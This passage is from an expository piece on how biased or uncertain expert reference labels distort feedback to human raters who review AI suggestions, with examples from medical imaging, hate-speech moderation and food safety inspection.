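Because most eyes had little or no damage, the majority vote was right on 98% of images about whether damage was at least moderate, even though it missed 12% of the images that matter most, those with at least moderate damage. A grader who always agreed with the consensus but received feedback based on the majority vote would get 35 false corrections. In 25 of them, the grader would be told that damage was less than moderate when it wasn't. The grader would probably learn to report damage less often.

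Some of the experts' errors had a pattern. A separate panel of three ophthalmologists graded the same images, and a retina specialist looked for the likely reason wherever their majority differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels, explained 36% of the 193 disagreements. Another 20% concerned artefacts, such as dust on the lens, which can look like disease in image after image. When judging swelling at the centre of the retina, some retina specialists had also counted deposits up to twice as far from the centre as the protocol allowed, a difference they resolved in discussion.

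Krause and colleagues also show how a poor reference can hide a real difference. They gave a detection model sharper images and measured its ability to spot mild or worse damage, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score hardly improved when judged against the majority vote, but rose from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged against the consensus.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how changing the reference labels affects measured reliance on AI. They asked 51 secondary-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with and once without help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. They scored the same decisions against labels from a public repository and against those of a new panel of one radiologist and two trainees, who saw neither the repository's labels nor the classifier's output. The panel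 considered 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to label.

| | Repository labels, all 50 images | Repository labels, 27 clear images | Panel labels, 27 clear images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | – | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | – | 80.8% |
| Odds ratio for the benefit of AI | 1.23 (significant) | 1.14 (not significant) | 1.16 (not significant) |
| Over-reliance, as a share of all decisions with AI | 15.6% | 11.4% | 7.8% |

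The middle column shows that the benefit of AI was no longer significant mainly because the unclear images dropped out, not because the panel changed the other labels. But the benefit was also not significant when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted the unclear ones either all as healthy or all as diseased.

The last fall in over-reliance, from 11.4% to 7.8%, comes from five images that were labelled healthy in the repository but diseased by the panel, not from any change in students' behaviour. On three of them, the classifier had suggested disease, and students' 101 acceptances of these suggestions changed from over-reliance to good judgement. On the other two, the classifier had suggested a healthy knee, and 51 acceptances changed from good judgement to over-reliance.

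The new panel isn't clearly better than the repository. Its members' separate grades agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). There is also no evidence that the classifier shared the repository's errors, although it was trained on other labels from the same collection. The classifier matched the repository on 61% of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with the repository, compared with 82% of the rest. However, the researchers chose the images to set the mix of classifier errors, so this result can't rule out shared errors in general.

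Neither study gave people feedback, so although they show how inaccurate references can be, they don't show how false corrections affect the people who receive them.

### Blind labels, more experts and discussion

The most direct way to avoid references that are biased towards the model is to have experts label the known items without seeing its suggestions. This takes more expert time, and the experts lose suggestions that sometimes catch things people overlook, as happened in the *WhoSaidIt* project. Blind labelling also can't remove errors that the model learned from the experts.

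An organisation can recover some of the benefit by comparing the blind labels with the model's afterwards. If the experts are right on 95% of items and the model on 90%, with unrelated errors, the two will differ on 14% of items. Reviewing only those would uncover 90% of the experts' errors. The reviewers shouldn't know which label came from the model. Even so, every change they make will bring the reference closer to the model, so careless reviewing would reintroduce the bias that blind labelling was meant to prevent.

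Asking several experts reduces random errors. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. In the study by Krause and colleagues, individual ophthalmologists caught 75% to 76% of the cases of moderate or worse damage. Their majority vote caught 83.8%, close to the 85% or so expected if their misses had been independent. But this comparison can't reveal damage that the retina specialists all missed as well. Voting also increases errors on items that most experts get wrong, as it did for the rare blood cells in Epping's data.

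Adjudication goes further by having the experts explain their judgments. When Schaekermann and colleagues used it on their retinal images, three specialists independently agreed on 329 of 499 cases. They discussed the other 170 in writing until all three agreed or they had completed 15 rounds, five for each specialist. Discussing a third of all cases takes a lot of the specialists' time, but a labelling platform would need to do it only for its known items. Krause and colleagues adjudicated a set equal to about 0.2% of their training images and still improved their model.

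Experts discuss only the items on which they disagree, so the procedure does not correct errors they all make. If all three specialists overlooked the same damage, they never discussed the image, and their mistake counted as the right answer. The retina specialists also helped set the standard that the researchers judged them by, so their real error rates may be higher than the published ones.

Discussion doesn't produce certainty either. In Baltay's panel, some images with identical sets of initial grades ended up with different final grades. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that when a third expert settles a disagreement between two others, the decision is just one more opinion, since another adjudicator might have decided differently. The argument is weaker when the adjudicator notices that a colleague misread the rules. But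 an organisation that stores only the final label can't tell later whether the adjudicator corrected such a mistake or decided a close call.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

Statistical methods can estimate how accurate each expert is even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the best-known method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for errors in patient records and applied it to five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

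The calculation starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each expert makes each kind of error. It then uses these error rates to work out how probable each label is for each item, giving more weight to experts who seem reliable. It estimates the error rates again using these probabilities instead of the first guess, and repeats both steps until the figures barely change.

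*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) illustrates this kind of analysis with three readers who checked chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs.

| Reader | Estimated miss rate | Miss rate if the majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 25.1% | 15.8% |

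Judging readers by the majority vote makes them look better, partly because each reader's own vote helps to form the majority. The statistical estimates also show which lone dissenters to take seriously. Let θ be the share of workers with thickening, β each reader's miss rate and α each reader's false-alarm rate. If only reader 1 reports thickening, the probability that it is there is

θ(1 − β₁)β₂β₃ / [θ(1 − β₁)β₂β₃ + (1 − θ)α₁(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)]

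With Walter and Irwig's estimates of 5.4% for θ and 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0% for the three false-alarm rates, this probability is about 27%. If only reader 2 reports thickening, it is about 6%. A majority vote would treat the two cases alike and clear both workers.

The method needs at least three experts per item. With two experts and two labels, it would have to estimate five unknowns from only three independent counts. With three experts, it has seven unknowns and seven counts, so testing its assumptions requires a fourth expert. The method also needs a lot of data. Even with 1,692 workers, the standard errors of the miss rates were between 11 and 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the workers had thickening.

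A more serious limit is that the calculation assumes experts err independently, given the true label. Readers 1 and 3 look better than reader 2, but Walter and Irwig note that shared errors between readers 1 and 3 would also explain the data. If most of an organisation's experts have followed the same wrong suggestions, the calculation will count their shared errors as correct and underrate the expert who judged independently. For the same reason, the organisation can't use fewer experts by treating the model, a rater and one expert as three independent judges. If the rater always accepted the model's labels, the expert would look unreliable.

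Raters' answers can still help to find wrong reference decisions if the raters answered before seeing a suggestion. Suppose three raters, each right 80% of the time, independently contradict a reference decision from a source that is right 95% of the time. The chance that the reference decision is wrong is then 77%. An organisation could send such items back to its experts before correcting anyone. If the three raters had already seen the suggestion, they might agree only because they had all accepted it.

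### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Feedback can also reflect how certain the experts' answer is. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two sources of doubt. Annotation uncertainty comes from slips, inexperience or unclear instructions during labelling, and using better experts, or more of them, can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty comes from the item itself, as when a photograph doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, and adding experts generally won't help.

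The method replaces the single reference label with a range of possible ones. It uses the experts' answers to generate many plausible sets of probabilities for the labels. A label's certainty is the share of these sets in which it is the most probable. The method scores each decision against all of the plausible answers, so a decision that matches only some of them gets partial credit.

With two labels, five experts and a neutral starting assumption, a simple version works like this:

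| Experts' votes | Certainty of the majority label | Credit for choosing the other label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 4 to 1 | 89% | 0.11 |
| 3 to 2 | 66% | 0.34 |

A rater who agreed with the two experts in the minority of a 3–2 split would learn that the label was uncertain, instead of just being told they were wrong.

Stutz and colleagues applied their method to photographs of skin conditions, for which dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses from a list of 419. For at least a quarter of the cases, the certainty of the top diagnosis was well below 100%. In one case, either a harmless growth of blood vessels (haemangioma) or a dangerous cancer (melanoma) could rank first. A classifier's measured accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points, depending on which plausible answers the researchers scored it against.

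These certainties depend on how much the organisation trusts its experts, which it has to decide for itself. Counting every vote twice in the table would raise the certainty of a 3–2 majority from 66% to 73%. Stutz and colleagues therefore report results for a range of settings. They also assume that experts judge independently, so if five experts all accepted the same wrong suggestion, the wrong label would get a certainty of 98%. Certainty describes what similar experts would probably say, which may be wrong.

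The method was designed for evaluating AI models and was not tested as feedback. Raters might find probabilities fairer than verdicts, or they might dismiss any correction that isn't fully certain.

### Leaving out the disputed items

The simplest way to avoid false corrections is to give feedback only on items where the experts agreed. Elangovan's evidence supports this for scores. Five radiologists labelled 500 chest X-rays for nine findings each, and three other radiologists then judged the same X-rays. The other three matched the first five about 95% of the time when all five had agreed on a finding, but matched the majority only 63% of the time when the vote had been 3 to 2.

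Disputed items also make it hard to tell good judges from poor ones. On whether an X-ray showed a medical device such as a tube, the radiologists' F1 score was 0.98 when the five had agreed, more than 0.20 above the AI models that Elangovan and colleagues tested. On items with a 3–2 split, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' score of about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, and an organisation could do the same for its raters.

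Giving feedback only on items where the experts are unanimous has a drawback, because experts mostly agree on easy items. Suppose they are unanimous on 70% of known items and right on 99% of those, but right on only 75% of the disputed ones. A rater is right on 90% of the unanimous items and 70% of the disputed ones. If errors are unrelated within each group, 30% of the corrections the rater receives would be false. Leaving out the disputed items would cut this to 8%, but it would also remove about half of the true corrections, all of them on the kind of item where the rater needs the most help.

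The model probably also makes fewer errors on easy items, so keeping only items on which the experts were unanimous would leave fewer that the model got wrong. Schroeder's comprehension questions, which showed no effect of the suggestions, came from excerpts on which nearly all of 15 annotators had agreed. Requiring unanimity also doesn't catch mistakes that all the experts made.

An organisation can treat scoring and teaching differently. It could calculate raters' scores from unanimous items and tell them that the score covers the easier part of the queue. It could also show them the disputed items and the experts' reasons, without counting either answer as an error.

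## When experts disagree about the right answer

Some posts divide experts who have read them carefully and know the rules. Suppose a minority faith holds a street parade, and a user posts, "These people should keep their festivals off our streets." The AI suggestion is "hate speech", and a rater accepts it. The platform then asks ten experts. Six choose "hate speech" because the user wants to keep a religious group out of public life. The other four choose "not hate speech" because the user objects to an event and doesn't attack anyone for their religion.

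Whether the rater gets a correction depends on which experts the platform asks. If it asked only one of the ten, chosen at random, the reference decision would have a 40% chance of being "not hate speech". With a majority vote of three, the chance would still be about 33%. Even with all ten answers, if the experts are a random sample from a large pool, the share of the pool that would choose "hate speech" could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

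### Disagreements that more information would settle

A task can lack a single right answer because it is ambiguous or vague. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* defines a task as ambiguous if there is too little context to infer what a speaker meant, and as vague if a central concept, such as "stereotype", is poorly defined.

The experts may disagree about the festival post both because they lack facts and because the rule is unclear. If they learned that the same user had repeatedly called for the faith's members to leave the country, two of the four dissenters might change their minds, making the split 8 to 2. The other two might still think the platform's rule covers attacks on people but not on their festivals. More facts about the post wouldn't settle that question, but the people who write the rules could settle it by adding a sentence about religious events.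 An expert might also understand the rule and think it is wrong. A new sentence would tell this expert which label to enter but wouldn't change their opinion.

Missing knowledge can look like a difference of opinion. In *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces* (Ara, Salemi and colleagues, 2024), four disaster-management experts and four volunteers labelled tweets about Hurricane Ian by whether they concerned transport or damaged infrastructure. The volunteers marked irrelevant tweets because of words like "cars" and "bridges", and missed relevant ones that only someone with inside knowledge would recognise. Ara and colleagues then built an interface with hints about both problems and tested it on 13 volunteers. These volunteers thought it closed the knowledge gap better than two other designs, but they were about as accurate with an interface that only highlighted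 relevant words.

One of the experts also described a disagreement that hints would not settle. Even when both know the same facts, a driver stuck in high water considers the situation an emergency, while an official responsible for the whole county may not.

An organisation can find out why its experts disagree by giving them the missing context and asking them again. It can then ask those who still disagree whether they read the rule differently or object to it. Raters can learn the context and the clarified rule from feedback, but feedback can't show them that an objection to the rule is mistaken.

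### What a 6–4 split can hide

The ten experts had to pick one label each. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call this forced choice and compare it with asking people for every label they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. If nobody makes a slip, the share of experts who choose "hate speech" is

h + fb

where h is the share who find only "hate speech" reasonable, b is the share who find both labels reasonable, and f is the chance that someone in this undecided group picks "hate speech". Very different panels can therefore produce the same split.

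| Experts who find only "hate speech" reasonable | Only "not hate speech" | Both labels | Choices of those who find both reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 "hate speech", 2 "not hate speech" |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 "hate speech", 4 "not hate speech" |

In the bottom row, a rater who chose "not hate speech" would get a correction even though all ten experts consider that label reasonable.

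Forced choice can also make people who hold the same opinion seem to disagree. Suppose the experts and a rater find both labels reasonable on 100 posts, but when in doubt, each expert picks "hate speech" 90% of the time and the rater picks it 10% of the time. The rater would match any one expert on only about 18 posts. The rater would learn from the feedback to lean the other way when in doubt, which may be useful to know, but a score of 18% would make them look incompetent.

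Guerdan and colleagues tested how forced choice affects the selection of "judge" models, which are LLMs that rate the output of other AI systems. Using toxicity ratings of online comments, they found that the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple reasonable answers. That figure comes from a version of the paper that covered five LLMs and one dataset. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers nine LLMs and 11 rating tasks and reports losses of up to 31%. The researchers ranked models and gave no feedback to human raters, but an organisation that ranks its raters by agreement with forced-choice labels uses much the same method and could make the same mistake.

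### How raters learn to predict an expert

Suppose the platform takes its reference decisions from a single expert. On 100 contested posts, the model's suggestion matches this expert's answer 60 times. A rater who accepts every suggestion therefore has an agreement rate of 60%.

After several months of feedback, the rater has noticed that this expert is strict about religion and lenient about jokes. The rater now keeps 55 of the 60 suggestions the expert agrees with and overrules 30 of the other 40, so the agreement rate rises to 85%. Discrimination (d′) rises from zero to about 2.1. The rater has stopped rubber-stamping, because predicting the expert's answers requires reading the posts. But because the rater is now trying to predict those answers, their own judgment matters as little as it did when they copied the model.

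Comparing the rater's answers with those of a second expert, which the rater has never seen, could show whether the rater has learned only the first expert's habits. Suppose the two experts agree on 55 of the 100 posts. A rater who has learned only the first expert's habits will match the second on about 54. If the rater has learned something both experts know, such as a rule the rater had misunderstood, agreement with both should rise.

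None of the studies covered here measured this shift, but raters have a strong incentive to make it if their scores depend on one person's answers. If five raters have all learned to predict the same expert, they may vote 5 to 0 on a post that would split a fresh panel, and the organisation would mistake one person's opinion for a consensus.

The harm this does depends on what the labels are for. If the expert faithfully represents the platform's policy, predicting the expert's labels is close to doing the job.

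### The case for one standard

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two aims of labelling. In prescriptive annotation, people apply one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. In descriptive annotation, they give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. Röttger and colleagues consider neither aim superior, but they think anyone who commissions labels should choose one. Their example of a job for prescriptive annotation is content moderation, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reaches the same conclusion.

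Fairness is the best argument for one standard. If raters follow their own views on the festival post, and their views divide as the experts' did, the platform removes it 60% of the time and leaves it up 40%, depending on who reviews it. Decisions in public agencies can also depend heavily on the reviewer. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports that among New York immigration judges with more than 100 asylum cases each, one granted 6% of claims and another 91%, although the office assigned cases without regard to their merits. Few applicants would accept such variation on the grounds that differences of opinion are informative.

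A written standard also makes someone accountable. Users can read a rule, challenge it and campaign to change it, which they can't do with the private views of thousands of raters. When raters disagree under a prescriptive standard, either somebody has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the organisation can act on either problem. Röttger and colleagues accept that gaps will remain. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, and even legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

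People can follow a shared standard even on a subject as divisive as hate speech. Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets. The table shows the average agreement between annotators and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

| Question | Further instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
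| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about criteria and adding a short definition did not improve agreement. The annotators with the short definition disagreed about mostly the same posts as those who gave their personal views, so they had probably fallen back on their own opinions. The detailed guidelines did improve agreement, even though the annotators who used them received no feedback. An organisation whose raters disagree should therefore improve its guidelines before it spends money on correcting the raters. However, the experiment measured only agreement, and a group can agree on a bad rule.

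### The case for keeping the variation

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to the assumption that variation between annotators is noise. People may differ because a question is subjective or because several answers are plausible, and discarding those differences affects the data, the models trained on it and the tests of those models. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, propose "crowd truth", which means collecting many people's answers to each item and using the spread to represent the range of reasonable interpretations.

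Much of the variation is also linked to annotators' demographics. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and other research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate social media comments as toxic. If six experts from the majority population outvote four from the parade's own community, the split shows that the rule protects some people less well than others, which a single label would hide. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) argues that majority votes create artificial data because they hide the ambiguity of the items.

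Feedback could do more lasting damage than a majority vote. After a vote, an organisation can keep the original answers and review them later. If feedback has taught the four dissenters to answer like the other six, there are no dissenting answers to keep. The platform would then lose its warning that a rule is unclear or unjust, while its agreement figures would improve. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, describe a "consensus trap" in which researchers treat disagreement as a technical fault and lose the social information in it.

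Aroyo and Welty go further and claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement. This is harder to defend when people review AI suggestions, because raters who all accept the same suggestion agree completely even if it is false. An organisation can learn from the spread of answers only if people reached them independently, so keeping the variation is another reason to prevent rubber-stamping. The spread also includes mistakes, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that in descriptive annotation these are hard to tell from real differences in belief.

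The case for one standard seems stronger for deciding whether a post stays up, because users need equal treatment and the platform has to answer for its rules. It is much weaker for a dataset meant to record what people find offensive. Agreement with an expert doesn't measure how well a reviewer does that task, so feedback should be limited to slips such as misreading the post.

A platform can get both kinds of information by asking both of Röttger's questions about some posts. Raters would say whether the post meets the criteria and whether they personally find it hateful, and they would get feedback only on the first answer. The corrections might still influence their personal answers, so the platform should also ask the second question to some people who receive no feedback.

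### Three messages about the festival post

The platform still has to decide what to tell the rater who accepted the label "hate speech". It could report the majority answer, how the experts' answers were split, or the reasons on each side.

| Message | What the rater can learn | What it can reveal about rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| "Our experts chose 'hate speech', and so did you." | Which label to enter on similar posts | Nothing from this post, since a careful rater and a rubber-stamper could both get this message |
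| "Six experts chose 'hate speech' and four chose 'not hate speech'." | That the post is a close call, but not why | Very little from close splits; acceptance of suggestions that nearly all experts reject is more informative |
| "Six thought the user wanted to exclude a religious group. Four thought the user objected only to an event." | Which details matter and where the rule is unclear | Whether the rater's own reason fits the post, if the rater recorded one before seeing the message |

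Feedback that gives the majority verdict is the easiest to act on, and it is the right feedback once the platform has adopted the majority's reading as its rule. Until then, a rater who thought hard and sided with the four experts in the minority gets the same feedback as one who misread the post.

Showing raters the distribution corrects that impression, but scoring them on it would bring the problem back. Suppose a rater's score for each post is the share of experts who agree with them, which is 0.6 for "hate speech" and 0.4 for "not hate speech". A rater who always chooses the majority label scores 0.6 per post. A rater who judges as the experts do chooses that label only 60% of the time and averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Raters would therefore score highest by guessing what most experts think, or by accepting the AI suggestion if the model predicts that well. Showing the distribution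 without scoring raters on it is safer.

Raters can learn the most from the experts' reasons. A rater who reads them can apply the distinction between a group and its events to the next post, even if the platform hasn't chosen a side. But reasons take longer to write and read, and a rater can copy a plausible one from the AI's explanation. The rater's recorded reason is therefore most informative on posts where the AI gave no explanation.

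None of the studies covered here compared these three messages. Schaekermann's retina graders saw either the answers alone or the answers with the specialists' discussions. Nobody received a distribution, and the specialists held their discussions to reach a single right answer. In the debate experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters read the opposing arguments before they decided, so they received help with the decision rather than feedback on it. A platform could compare the messages itself in a randomised trial that tests raters on both contested and clear-cut posts.

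### Testing for rubber-stamping without a right answer

On a contested post, accepting a suggestion is never clearly wrong. The platform can still find out whether suggestions influence raters by choosing at random which suggestion each rater sees. Half the raters would see "hate speech" next to the festival post, and the other half "not hate speech". If 85% of the first group and 30% of the second choose "hate speech", the suggestion has shifted the share choosing that label by 55 percentage points. Schroeder and colleagues used a similar approach when they compared raters with and without suggestions.

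The method also works for one rater over many posts. With two labels, someone who ignores random suggestions will match about half of them, whatever their opinions. If a rater follows the suggestion on a share p of the posts and uses their own judgement on the rest, the share of suggestions they match, m, is

m = p + (1 − p)/2

so p = 2m − 1. A rater who matches 32 of 40 random suggestions has an m of 80% and an estimated p of 60%. With only 40 posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%.

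A high p isn't always a fault. Someone who finds both labels reasonable may go with the model's suggestion, which is sensible if the model is usually reliable. The platform should therefore compare p on close calls with p on posts where the experts were nearly unanimous. It should also tell raters in advance that some suggestions are tests, and keep the resulting labels out of its data.

### Feedback from colleagues

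Reviewers can get feedback from each other instead of from an expert's answer. Ho tested this among food safety inspectors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. The health department randomly assigned half of its inspectors to peer review for 16 weeks. One day a week, each visited restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. The department used these differences in weekly meetings to identify confusing parts of the health code and produce guidance. The other half worked as before.

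Inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed about 60% of the time. In one restaurant, for example, two inspectors watched someone make Caesar dressing with raw eggs and disagreed about whether to cite it. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the county's food protection programme, explain that inspectors differed in how serious they thought a risk was and how they applied the code to the case. The federal model code alone is nearly 800 pages long.

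The effects also appeared in more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors did alone. Peer review led inspectors to find and score 17% to 19% more violations, and appeared to make them more consistent with one another. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations.

That pattern fits a change in threshold. If one inspector averages two violations per visit and another six, and the lenient one starts citing 3.4, the overall average rises by 17.5% and the gap between them narrows, even if the extra citations are mostly trivial. But some inspectors also learned to look in new places. Several learned from a veteran who routinely asked deli managers to take apart their meat slicers, because a slicer can look spotless and still be dirty inside. Ho's main results count citations and measure consistency, so they can't show how much of the increase came from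 better detection. They also can't separate the effect of the paired visits from the effects of the weekly meetings and the new guidance.

For labelling, the trial supports using discussion to make people more consistent and to find gaps in the rules. But the inspectors saw no AI suggestions, and two raters who had seen the same suggestion would be less likely to disagree. Raters should therefore label the post separately, without the suggestion, before they compare notes. Peers can also pick up a shared habit from each other, much as they can from an expert.

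The county later found a way to handle some of the variation without changing anyone's judgement. *Improving the Reliability of Food Safety Disclosure* describes how the county's restaurant grades combine several inspections and compare restaurants within the same inspector's area, so that a strict inspector doesn't lower the grade of every restaurant they visit. This works for ranking restaurants, but a platform couldn't use it to decide whether to remove the festival post.

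### Learning when to question the AI

In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) studied decisions about whether to investigate reports of child maltreatment. These decisions have no suitable answer key, and *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes the difficulty at an agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there focus on whether a child is in short-term danger, while their AI tool predicts much later events that serve as indirect signs of risk, so a worker can be right to reject a prediction that later comes true.

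Kawakami and colleagues therefore define good reliance by how people reach a decision. They use the term "critical use" for weighing the AI's prediction against knowledge that only the human has. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised making AI-assisted screening decisions quickly and with nothing at stake. Their pattern of disagreement with the AI came to resemble that of experienced workers. Their explanations also showed that they had used the written case narratives, which the model never saw, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

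Deciding more like experienced workers does not necessarily mean judging better. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior staff at a child abuse hotline were far more likely than others to send reports for investigation, even when the algorithm's risk score and other details of the case were the same. Novices who learn to disagree with the AI the way senior staff do may be copying this tendency to investigate.

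The explanations are better evidence, because they show what people based their decisions on. A rater might reject "hate speech" for the festival post because the parade had blocked the entrance to a hospital that morning, which the model could not have known. Some experts might still choose "hate speech", but the rater has clearly assessed the post.
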